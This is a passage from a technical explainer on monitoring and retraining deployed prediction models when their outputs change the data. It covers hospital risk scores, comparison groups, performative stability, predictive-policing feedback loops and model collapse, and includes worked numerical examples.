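The 40% and the 24% are both correct, but they measure different things. The 40% reflects the model's standalone performance, which is how well it predicts what would happen under a fixed treatment, leaving aside any actions its predictions prompt. Neither figure shows whether the model helps patients.

| Question | Answer for the flagged patients | Data needed |
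|---|---|---|
| How well does the model predict under a fixed treatment? | 40% would have the complication untreated | Outcomes under that treatment, from random assignment or valid weighting |
| How well do its outputs match what the hospital observes? | 24% have the complication | Outcomes for all flagged patients, or for a random sample |
| Does using the model improve outcomes? | Not yet known | Outcomes for similar patients whose doctors do not see the outputs |

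Suppose that without the model, doctors would have treated 300 of the same patients, again at random. There would have been 340 complications, so using the model prevented 100. But if doctors would have treated 900 of them anyway, there would have been 220 complications, so using the model caused 20 more by leading doctors to treat fewer people. The 40% and the 24% are the same in both cases. To find out which case applies, the hospital could run the model for a further group of patients and store the flags without showing them to anyone.

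*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends tracking treatment patterns and patient outcomes as well as the model's errors, but leaves the causes of failure to future work.

### Monitoring a readmission model

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared ways to monitor standalone performance. They simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the doctor either schedules a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. The model makes a separate prediction for each option. The hospital can monitor any of three criteria:

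- **Average accuracy:** Enough of the patients whom the model expects to return do return, and enough of the others do not.
- **Accuracy by group:** The same is true within each of several chosen groups of patients.
- **Overconfidence:** In no group are the predicted risks more extreme than the true ones by more than a set tolerance.

The hospital can check each criterion with observational data, where doctors decide freely, or with randomised data, where the hospital assigns follow-up with known probabilities. Both accuracy criteria require weighting. With observational data, the hospital must first learn how often doctors choose follow-up for each kind of patient. It must also assume that every patient had some chance of each option, and that its records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. An accurate model can undermine the first assumption, because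 doctors who trust it will rarely go against it.

The overconfidence check needs no weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the option that patient received.

In the simulations, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed at patient 500 of 4,000. Feng and colleagues varied which option the change affected, which patients it affected, and whether their risk moved by 10 or 20 percentage points. Every monitor used a cumulative-sum chart with a false alarm rate of 10%. For comparison, one monitor did not adjust for the doctors' choices.

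The unadjusted monitor was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but partly for the wrong reason, since measured accuracy had already dropped when doctors began to act on the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that did adjust, the overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its advantage tended to be greater when the change was small or affected few patients. Its alarms are harder to interpret, though, because they may come from a very small group or from a model that was never well calibrated.

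Randomised data gave faster detection only when the change affected patients who got follow-up. In the observational data, doctors discharged most patients without follow-up, so the hospital already had plenty of outcomes for that group. Randomising reduced the number of these outcomes, so changes in that group took longer to detect.

Randomising also makes the weights less extreme. Under the simulation's formula, a patient whose predicted risk drops by 30 points with follow-up has an 86% chance of receiving follow-up in the observational data and a 65% chance in the randomised data. If that patient goes without follow-up, their outcome counts for about seven people in the observational data but only about three in the randomised data. The less extreme weights helped the accuracy criteria more than the overconfidence check, which worked about equally well with either kind of data.

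Feng and colleagues conclude that checking this model for overconfidence with observational data would be reasonable. Their conclusion is based on simulated patients with two characteristics each and assumes that the doctors' choices can be explained from the records. Adjusting for treatment does not remove every bias either. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients because the model once rated them as high-risk, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

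### Monitoring only the untreated patients

A hospital could instead leave the treated patients out of the analysis. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this gives valid results. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate is a poor guide to everyone else's. The monitor should therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk over time. This is valid under either of two conditions:

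- **Conditional exchangeability:** Among patients with the same prediction, the treated and the untreated would have fared equally well without treatment. The hospital can also take other recorded characteristics into account.
- **Time-constant selection bias:** The untreated patients differ from all patients with the same prediction, but the difference stays the same over time.

Suppose doctors decide whom to treat partly from signs of illness that the records omit, so among patients with a true and predicted risk of 40%, only 30% of the untreated have the complication. If that rate rises to 36% and the ten-point gap between it and the whole group's risk has not changed, the group's risk has risen to 46%. The hospital would measure the six-point increase correctly, even though the untreated rate is lower than the group's risk. But if doctors have also begun to rely more on the unrecorded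 signs, and the gap has grown to 16 points, the untreated rate would stay at 30% and the monitor would miss the increase.

In a simulation where doctors' behaviour and patients' risk changed at the same moment, the chance of detection dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this timing unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model got worse. However, a pandemic could change both at once.

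Too much trust in a model can also hide a change. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the predictions, doctors who treated patients at a rate equal to the predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change was largest among high-risk patients, detecting it took much longer with the most trusting doctors because they left few of those patients untreated. If doctors treat 98% of high-risk patients, a monitor that needs outcomes from 90 untreated patients has to wait for 4,500 high-risk patients. Trust made little difference when the change was equally large among low-risk patients.

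Monitoring untreated patients may therefore not be enough for a hospital that expects changes among the patients it usually treats. Feng and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work: warning staff against relying too heavily on the model, and randomly withholding its recommendations for some patients where this is ethical.

### Updating and monitoring with separate data

A hospital that keeps updating its model should not monitor it with the same outcomes it uses for the updates. Suppose the true risk of a complication in a group is 40%, but by chance six of ten patients have it. A model retrained on those ten might predict 45% for the next patients, who will then tend to do better than predicted. Anyone who knew about the six complications could have expected this. The monitor's false alarm rate is reliable only if the earlier outcomes in its data don't help predict the next outcome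 once the model's prediction is known.

Feng and colleagues therefore use each patient's data either for updating or for monitoring, which slows both. If 60% of outcomes go to the monitor, collecting 90 outcomes requires 150 untreated patients.

Retraining can also delay alarms or prevent them. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues weakened the relation between inputs and outcomes after 50 patients. When they weakened it by 80%, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. When they weakened it by 50%, the model often corrected itself before the monitor had enough evidence, and fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm. Patients may benefit from the quick correction, but the hospital might never learn that something had changed. (Retraining on outcomes that treatment has altered, such as the 24%, creates another problem, which the next section covers.)

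They also ran the monitor on the records of 2,434 surgical patients. They trained a model to predict nausea after surgery, using data from January 2018 to May 2019, and then stopped updating it. They counted patients who received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs as untreated. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019 with a false alarm rate of 20%. The chart started to rise in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year.

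Feng and colleagues suggest several explanations: the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. The alarm does not show which of these was responsible. The model cannot have been the cause, because the researchers ran it on old records and no doctor acted on its predictions.

The model was then retrained after every ten patients, with 40% of the data used for updating and 60% for monitoring. Its ranking accuracy (AUC) rose from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63, and the monitor raised no alarm. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem, because the monitor started only in October 2020 and its baseline already included several months of the pandemic.

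### Comparison groups, staggered release and random audits

An operator can estimate a system's effect by using a comparison group, which consists of cases handled without the system's influence or by random assignment. In the first section, steady earners at the bank began to default at 25% instead of 10%, and the bank could not tell whether its own interest rates had caused the increase. Suppose it had given 500 randomly chosen steady earners the standard rate from the period of its training data, and 22% of them had defaulted. Outside change would then account for about 12 percentage points of the 15-point increase, and the model's pricing for about three.

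If the bank had 5,000 other steady earners, the margin of error on that three-point difference would be almost four points. The bank could be confident that most of the increase had outside causes, but it would not have shown that its pricing did any harm.

People in a comparison group may lose out. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Women in the comparison group would get no score, and doctors would treat them according to existing best practice. The next version of the score would learn from their outcomes, which the current version has not affected. A larger group makes the next version more accurate but leaves more women without a score. For N women in total and n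 in the comparison group, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a woman without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a woman whose score comes from a model trained on n cases.

For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two estimation methods gave best group sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, or about 3% of the total. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same for both (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little. By a rough calculation from these estimates, the smaller group would have 15 to 30 more cases than if its members had received scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used synthetic data for part of this work because the original data are not public.

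They argue that it can be unethical not to have a comparison group, because an inaccurate update affects everyone who gets a score. This assumes that the score helps. If nobody has shown that yet, the women without it may be better off. The argument is also weaker for small hospitals. Under a common assumption about how models improve with more data, the best size for the comparison group grows with the square root of the population. A hospital with 4,000 pregnancies would need about 1,000 women in the group, a quarter of its patients.

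Flagged patients who went untreated are a poor substitute for a comparison group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them and may not have recorded those reasons. Doctors may learn what kind of patient the score flags and start treating similar patients in the comparison group. To prevent this, the hospital can randomly assign doctors to see scores for all of their patients or for none. This requires more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between those patients' outcomes, the hospital would need about twice as many.

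If the hospital wants to measure standalone performance, it should randomise the treatment instead of access to the score. Many hospitals treat everyone above a fixed risk score, so they have no untreated high-risk patients to weight. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that pausing the treatment would solve this but might mean sending staff home. A randomised trial can keep staff as busy as before.

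Researchers analysed a trial in which a Michigan hospital randomly chose which of 1,518 discharged patients would get check-in calls. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than its existing index. Using only the patients without calls, the researchers needed a trial of more than 1,000 people for an 80% chance of confirming that the newer model was better. When they also used the patients who got calls, they needed a trial of only 200 people.

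To include patients who received a call, the method estimates what each one's risk would have been without it. In one part of the method, a patient with an estimated risk of 60% counts as 0.6 of a readmission and 0.4 of a non-readmission. The gain depends on how good these estimates are. The trial also doesn't show whether switching to the newer model would reduce readmissions.

Even a trial that randomises access to a model provides direct evidence about that model only. Doctors may respond differently to two models that make the same prediction about a patient. For example, they will probably pay less attention to a model that flags everyone. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) calculates limits on what such a trial can show about a replacement model. It assumes that a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as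 an incorrect one. It also assumes that predictions do not change the true labels, so its method does not suit a readmission model that prompts doctors to prevent readmissions.

Staggered release creates a temporary comparison group from the people who get the system later. Suppose a hospital chain introduces a readmission model at ten randomly chosen hospitals in January and at its other ten in July. By June, the readmission rate has fallen from 20% to 17% at the early hospitals but risen from 20% to 22% at the others. Judging by the early hospitals alone, the model seems to have lowered the rate by three percentage points. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the model lowered it by five. From July, every hospital has the model, so the chain can no longer separate its effect from outside change in this way.

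A random audit costs less and doesn't change anyone's care, but it reveals less about causes. An audit of the flagged patients would confirm the 24% figure but not explain it. A random audit can measure the system's standalone performance only if the outcome exists regardless of the decision.

| Method | Main cost | Ethical difficulty | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group without the outputs | Worse decisions for the group, if the system helps | Some people go without a possible benefit | The system's effect on outcomes, for as long as the group exists |
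| Random assignment of treatment | Running the trial | Some people miss a treatment their doctor would have chosen | Standalone performance and the treatment's effect |
| Staggered release | Slower introduction | Some people wait longer for a possible benefit | The system's effect on outcomes, until everyone has it |
| Random audit | Reviewers' time | Mainly privacy | How well outputs match outcomes, but usually not why |

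An operator that expects its system's effects to change over time should probably keep a small comparison group permanently, if it can do so ethically. This works less well when people affect one another. Drivers without a routing app still share the roads with those who use it, so comparing the two groups would miss any congestion the app causes for everyone. To measure that congestion, the operator would have to compare whole cities.

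### Tests for shifts caused by predictions

An ordinary test for distribution shift doesn't show whether the system caused the shift, and the operator's records may not show this either. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that if a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, records of inputs, predictions and outcomes are generally not enough to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the inputs. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this problem. A model that outputs only a few categories can also help, because people just above and below a cut-off are nearly alike but receive different predictions.

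In the test by Gower-Winter and Krempl, the operator randomly assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1. It then compares the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test, a standard test for a difference between proportions. If the outcome occurs in a share a₀ of cases after a prediction of 0 and a₁ after a prediction of 1, the estimated number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

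at the 5% significance level. In the flagged-patient example, if patients without a flag go untreated, the rates are 40% and 24%, and the formula gives 66 patients per group. With groups of that size, the test has only about an even chance of detecting the effect, because the expected result just reaches the threshold for significance. For an 80% chance, the operator should roughly double the number.

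The test was also tried on data from a fashion website that had randomly placed some recommendations on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section, but the test found no effect in the women's section. The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

The test compares averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. If a flag lowers the risk by ten points for half the patients and raises it by ten for the rest, the average stays the same. Few hospitals would agree to give patients random predictions. A bank could limit the test to applicants near its approval threshold, where a wrong decision presumably does the least harm, but it would learn little about other applicants.

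Predictions can also change who appears in the data. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, test for this by replacing some or all of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. They divide the range of one input into bands, predict 1 in some and 0 in others, and swap the predictions at regular intervals, such as every 1,000 cases. If cases become more common in the bands that currently get the favourable prediction, the predictions are probably attracting them, because an outside trend is unlikely to follow the swaps.

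In simulations, the test worked well despite sudden outside changes unless they happened more often than the swaps. On loan and water-quality data with artificial feedback, it detected all but the weakest effects almost every time. But in settings without feedback, it falsely detected an effect in up to 20% of runs, despite a 1% significance level. It also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

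A standard detector that monitors a model's error rate missed the feedback in every scenario because errors did not rise. The new test works best before the ordinary model has been in use for long. Once the population has fully adapted to that model, the data stop changing and the test has little to detect. The test also requires the operator to knowingly make some wrong predictions. Neither this test nor the one for outcomes has a track record in routine use.

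### Population changes and data faults

If the system did not cause the shift, the operator still has to find out what did. One possible cause is an ageing population, an example given by Fybish and Susnjak. Another is a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats these two kinds of cause separately because either can produce the same visible shift.

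Suppose the share of the bank's applicants with irregular incomes seems to rise from 20% to 50%. If the rise is real, the model's error rate goes from 16% to 25%, as in the first section. But if a faulty form has recorded 300 of the 800 steady earners as irregular, the model wrongly predicts default for the 270 of them who would repay. Its error rate is then 40%, and fixing the form would bring it back to 16%.

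Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes. This lets them estimate how well the model performs now, and how much a repair would improve it, without waiting for new outcomes. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of change generally made both estimates more accurate. The bank should check its data first, because it can look for such faults on the day of an alarm, while borrowers in a comparison group may take a year to default.

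## Deciding whether to retrain, restrict or withdraw the system

After an alarm, an operator can investigate while the system keeps running, restrict the system to some cases, have people review its outputs, restore an earlier version, retrain the model or withdraw the system. The operator can also combine these options, for example by adding review while engineers look for the cause.

| Response | Evidence that favours it | Main danger |
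|---|---|---|
| Investigate first | The cause is unclear, and another few weeks of use would do little harm | Harm continues in the meantime |
| Restrict use | The errors cluster in cases that staff can identify in advance | Excluded cases stop producing outcomes |
| Add human review | People catch many of the model's errors | Reviewers defer to the model |
| Restore an earlier version | The trouble began with an update, and the old version does better on current cases | The population has changed since |
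| Retrain | Outside events have changed the relation between inputs and outcomes | The new outcomes reflect the system's own actions |
| Withdraw | People do worse with the system than with whatever would replace it | The replacement has faults of its own |

### Acting before the cause is known

An alarm may go off because doctors successfully treated the patients a model flagged, as in the previous section, so a hospital has reason to investigate before it changes the model. In a simulation with a published hospital model, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* found that such treatment could lower the measured AUC significantly. A hospital that assumed the fall meant the model was failing might update or even abandon a model that was working.

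The operator also has to decide what to do while it investigates. Suppose the bank grants 100 loans a week to steady earners, and an alarm suggests that 25% of them will default instead of 10%. At $5,000 per default, the 15 extra defaults would cost $75,000 for every week of lending. Having loan officers review each application would cost $20,000 a week and prevent half of the extra defaults, which would save $37,500. The review is worth paying for if the bank thinks there is more than a 53% chance that the rise is real. The bank can't get that probability from the test's false alarm rate alone, because it also depends on how often risk really rises.

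The bank also needs to check that reviewers improve decisions. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns of automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct. An operator can measure this by asking reviewers to judge some cases before seeing the model's output.

Restricting the system's use takes less work than reviewing every decision if the errors are concentrated in one group of cases. If the extra defaults come from one town where a factory has closed, the bank can send that town's applications to loan officers and leave the rest to the model. It should still record the model's predictions for the town's applications, without using them in decisions, and compare them with later repayments. Otherwise it won't know when to lift the restriction.

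Withdrawal deserves serious thought when a system misses most of what it is meant to find. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in a test at a large academic centre, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* notes that its AUC was 0.63, while the vendor had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Even so, to judge whether patients would be better off without the model, a hospital would need to know how many cases its staff catch without the alerts.

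### Why restoring an old model may not restore the old population

If errors began to rise just after an update, going back to the previous version seems safe. Before switching back, the operator can test the old version by running it on current cases without acting on its outputs. This shows how well it predicts for today's population, but not how people will respond once it is back in use.

Restoring the old model would bring back the old distribution only if people's behaviour depended solely on the model in use, as the basic theory assumes. In the earlier example of the bank that refused everyone with an irregular income, half of that group stopped applying each year, so the number still applying fell from 200 to 50 in two years. If the bank then restored an older, more lenient model and a fifth of the people who had left came back each year, irregular earners would make up 9% of applicants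 after one year and 12% after two, compared with 20% originally.

The people who return may also differ from those who left, since the most creditworthy have probably found another lender. Applicants who learned to adjust their answers for the newer model may keep doing so. If a recession caused the errors, the older model's training data is even more out of date than the newer one's.

### When retraining helps

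Retraining works best when the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the system. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients a hospital would admit. It then simulated the model's use from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, performance declined mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 and accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%. Retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six.

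Clinical developers often receive simpler advice. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*, a review, describes a proposal to retrain or recalibrate models once a year. Recalibrating means correcting the predicted probabilities without changing how cases are ranked. For example, if complications now occur in 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 10%, and in 28% of those with a predicted risk of 20%, the hospital can multiply all predicted odds by about 1.6 and keep the rest of the model.

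Recalibration is a smaller repair than full retraining and will often be enough. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration got worse earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. Recalibration also needs fewer new cases because it estimates only one or two numbers. But it learns from the same outcomes as full retraining, so it is no safer when the system has changed those outcomes.

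### How retraining can end a treatment that works

The hospital in the previous section flagged 1,000 patients whose untreated risk was 40%. Doctors treated 800 of them, and 240 of the 1,000 had the complication, a rate of 24%. Suppose the hospital now retrains its model on these records without including who received treatment. The new model predicts a 24% risk for similar patients. If a flag requires a predicted risk of 30%, the model no longer flags them. If doctors treat only flagged patients, these patients go untreated, and 400 of the next 1,000 have the complication.

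The new model would look accurate when the hospital tested it on recent records, because those records show a risk of 24%, and it would fail only in use. The following year's records would then show a risk of 40%, and retraining on them would bring the flag back. If the hospital retrained every year on only the latest year's data, complications would alternate between 240 and 400 per 1,000.

Mixing old and new records delays the problem. With equal numbers of each, the average risk is 32%, and the system still flags the patients. Once new records make up more than 62.5% of the data, the average falls below 30% and the system stops flagging them. The hospital could therefore retrain several times before the harm began.

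To avoid this, the hospital has to estimate what patients' risk would be without treatment, by weighting the untreated patients or by keeping a comparison group. Either way, it needs a record of who was flagged and who was treated.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. In each test, they set the models to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured specificity.

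| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The model that predicts death loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

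If a model correctly leaves 800 of 1,000 survivors unflagged, losing a quarter of its specificity would raise the number of false alarms from 200 to 400. In the second scenario, one model spoils the training data for another that predicts something else, so a hospital that keeps careful records of only one model could miss the problem.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting and concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. The wide ranges come partly from the simulation's assumptions about clinicians and treatments, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data.

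### Repeated retraining and stable models

Retraining makes the hospital's flag appear and disappear indefinitely, but in other cases it can settle on one model. Perdomo and colleagues study repeated risk minimisation, in which the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys it next. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data its own deployment produces.

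In the coin example, the chance of default is 0.5 + μX + εθX, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and the model predicts 0.5 + θX. When the bank retrains, the model that best fits the current data predicts the current default rate, so the new θ is 0.2 + (0.2 × the old θ).

| Model | θ | Predicted default, irregular / steady | Actual default in use | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.1940 |
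| Retrained once | 0.24 | 74% / 26% | 74.8% / 25.2% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained twice | 0.248 | 74.8% / 25.2% | 75.0% / 25.0% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% / 16.7% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.1833 |

Under the stable model, 75% of irregular earners default, compared with 70% if the predictions had no effect. Yet the measured risk has fallen with each round of retraining. The calibration check revealed a four-point gap in the first model, but it can't detect this increase in defaults because the stable model is perfectly calibrated.

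Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The constants describe the population's response and the shape of the loss function:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one into the other.
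- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss, with respect to the parameters, can change when a case or the parameters change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which is its minimum curvature. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on every side of the best parameters.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss on those data differ by at most βεd. Because the curvature of the loss is at least γ, this difference shifts its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. After retraining, the two models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, every round brings them closer, and they converge to the same stable model.

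In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2. The distance from the stable model shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

Retraining can fail to settle if any of the conditions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is always 1 if the prediction is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so with each retraining the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The hospital's 30% cut-off has a similar effect, because a small change in predicted risk ends treatment for the whole group.

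The theorem assumes that the developer knows the data distribution exactly at each step. If the developer has only samples, retraining still gets close to the stable model, provided the samples are large enough and ε meets a stricter limit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a choice between releasing a model after every small update and collecting more data between releases. Frequent releases work well when the feedback is weak, but waiting for more data reaches stability faster when it is strong.

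Most operators can't rely on the theorem, because few know ε and the loss of a typical neural network is not strongly convex. They can still compare the predictions of successive models on a fixed set of cases. If the predictions change less with each retraining, the process is probably settling. If they swing back and forth or change by more each time, the operator should stop automatic retraining and find out why.

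### Why data from a stable model cannot reveal a better one

Suppose the bank has reached the stable model and wants to know whether the optimal one would be better. It tests the optimal model (θ = 0.333) on its current records, where 75% of irregular earners and 25% of steady earners default. The loss is 0.194, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. The loss would fall to 0.183 only if the bank deployed the optimal model, because deployment would change the default rates.

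A stable model is by definition the best fit to the data it brings about, so every other model of the same form would look worse on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an operator can check whether a model is stable using only that model's data, but checking whether it is optimal means comparing every possible model on the data each would bring about.

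The two kinds of model may be close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the models' parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes from one case to another. For the coin, this formula gives a maximum distance of 0.4, and the true distance is 0.083. A bank that wants to search for a better model has to try variations of its model on real applicants, and it should not judge those variations by squared error alone.

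A stable model can still work poorly for a minority group. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) simulated people who changed their inputs in response to a model, with 80% of them in one group and 20% in another. After 30 rounds of ordinary retraining, the model was about 89% accurate for the majority and 54% for the minority, and further retraining would not have helped.

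After retraining with a method that gives more weight to cases with high losses, accuracy in the setting with the weakest feedback rose 13 points to 67% for the minority and fell 21 points to 69% for the majority. Overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%. An operator would have to decide whether the minority's gain justified the majority's loss.

### Predictive policing

Police forces that use software to predict crime may create another kind of retraining loop. They send officers to the districts the software selects, the officers record the crimes they find there, and the software is retrained on those records, so its predictions can change without any change in actual crime.

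In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

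They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The algorithm predicted an ever larger gap in crime between targeted and other areas. No police force had acted on these predictions, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual forecasts. Critics also questioned the estimates of drug use. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that the loop doesn't depend on those estimates, since even a representative crime record becomes unrepresentative once the algorithm directs the patrols.

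In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved how extreme such a feedback loop can become. Their model uses an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, 52.4% of new balls are for B on average, which is the correct share. But B then gets more visits, so its share of the next balls rises above 52.4%. Once B has 90% of the balls in the urn, it receives 90.8% of new ones. In the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that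 depends on the starting records.

The proposed correction discards some records of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often they visit each area. Suppose the officer has spent 900 days in B and 100 in A, and has found 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. The police discard 90% of the records from B and 10% of those from A, leaving about 9.9 and 9, which is the same ratio as the true rates of 11% and 10%. The software needs no change, because the correction applies only to its inputs.

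Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where officers go. If reports make up half of the data and match the true rates, the officer goes to B on 53.6% of days instead of 100%, according to Ensign and colleagues' formula. However, in their simulations with PredPol's algorithm and Oakland data, deployment still drifted away from the true rates when the data included reported crimes. Once they applied the correction, it stayed near the true rates, with a lot of noise.

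The correction, which discards some of the officers' discoveries, assumes that reports and discoveries reflect true crime rates. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey data from Bogotá to simulate predictions when reporting rates differ between districts. Predicted hotspots moved from high-crime districts where victims reported fewer crimes to districts with more reporting, and the correction would not fix this.

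The main field evidence comes from a trial in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2013. Each day, police in three divisions received a map of 20 small target areas, selected by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial or ethnic mix of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on the algorithm's days, but the areas it selected also had more crime.

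This result does not refute the Oakland simulation. The Los Angeles algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car thefts, not from drug arrests, and Brantingham and colleagues advise pessimism about systems that use arrests. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it cannot show whether arrests were biased under both. It also did not examine where police would concentrate after years of use.

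A police force that withdraws predictive policing software still has to decide where to send its officers. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's algorithm in Baltimore with hot spots policing, an older method in which police map past crimes and patrol the areas where those crimes are most concentrated. They simulated 300 days in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

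Averaged over the period, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings. It had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings. The older method also had a feedback loop. In some settings, unlike in Oakland, both methods sent more police to white neighbourhoods.

Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster than that of hot spots policing and might become worse over a longer period. But their evidence is mixed. On one racial measure, a hot spots method that used only the latest month of data drifted fastest in five settings. A city that went back to its old method because of feedback might therefore not escape it, and should simulate both methods on its own data before choosing.

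Many police forces have already stopped using the early predictive policing applications. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), one speaker said that the original applications had "come and gone", although police still routinely use data to anticipate crime.

### Training on a model's own output

Language models can enter a similar loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. The feared result is model collapse, in which later models lose parts of the original distribution. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this happened when each generation learned from the output of the one before, and that rare content disappeared first.

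Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 random documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, a model that exactly reproduces its training data will never mention the disease, and neither will any successor trained only on that model's output.

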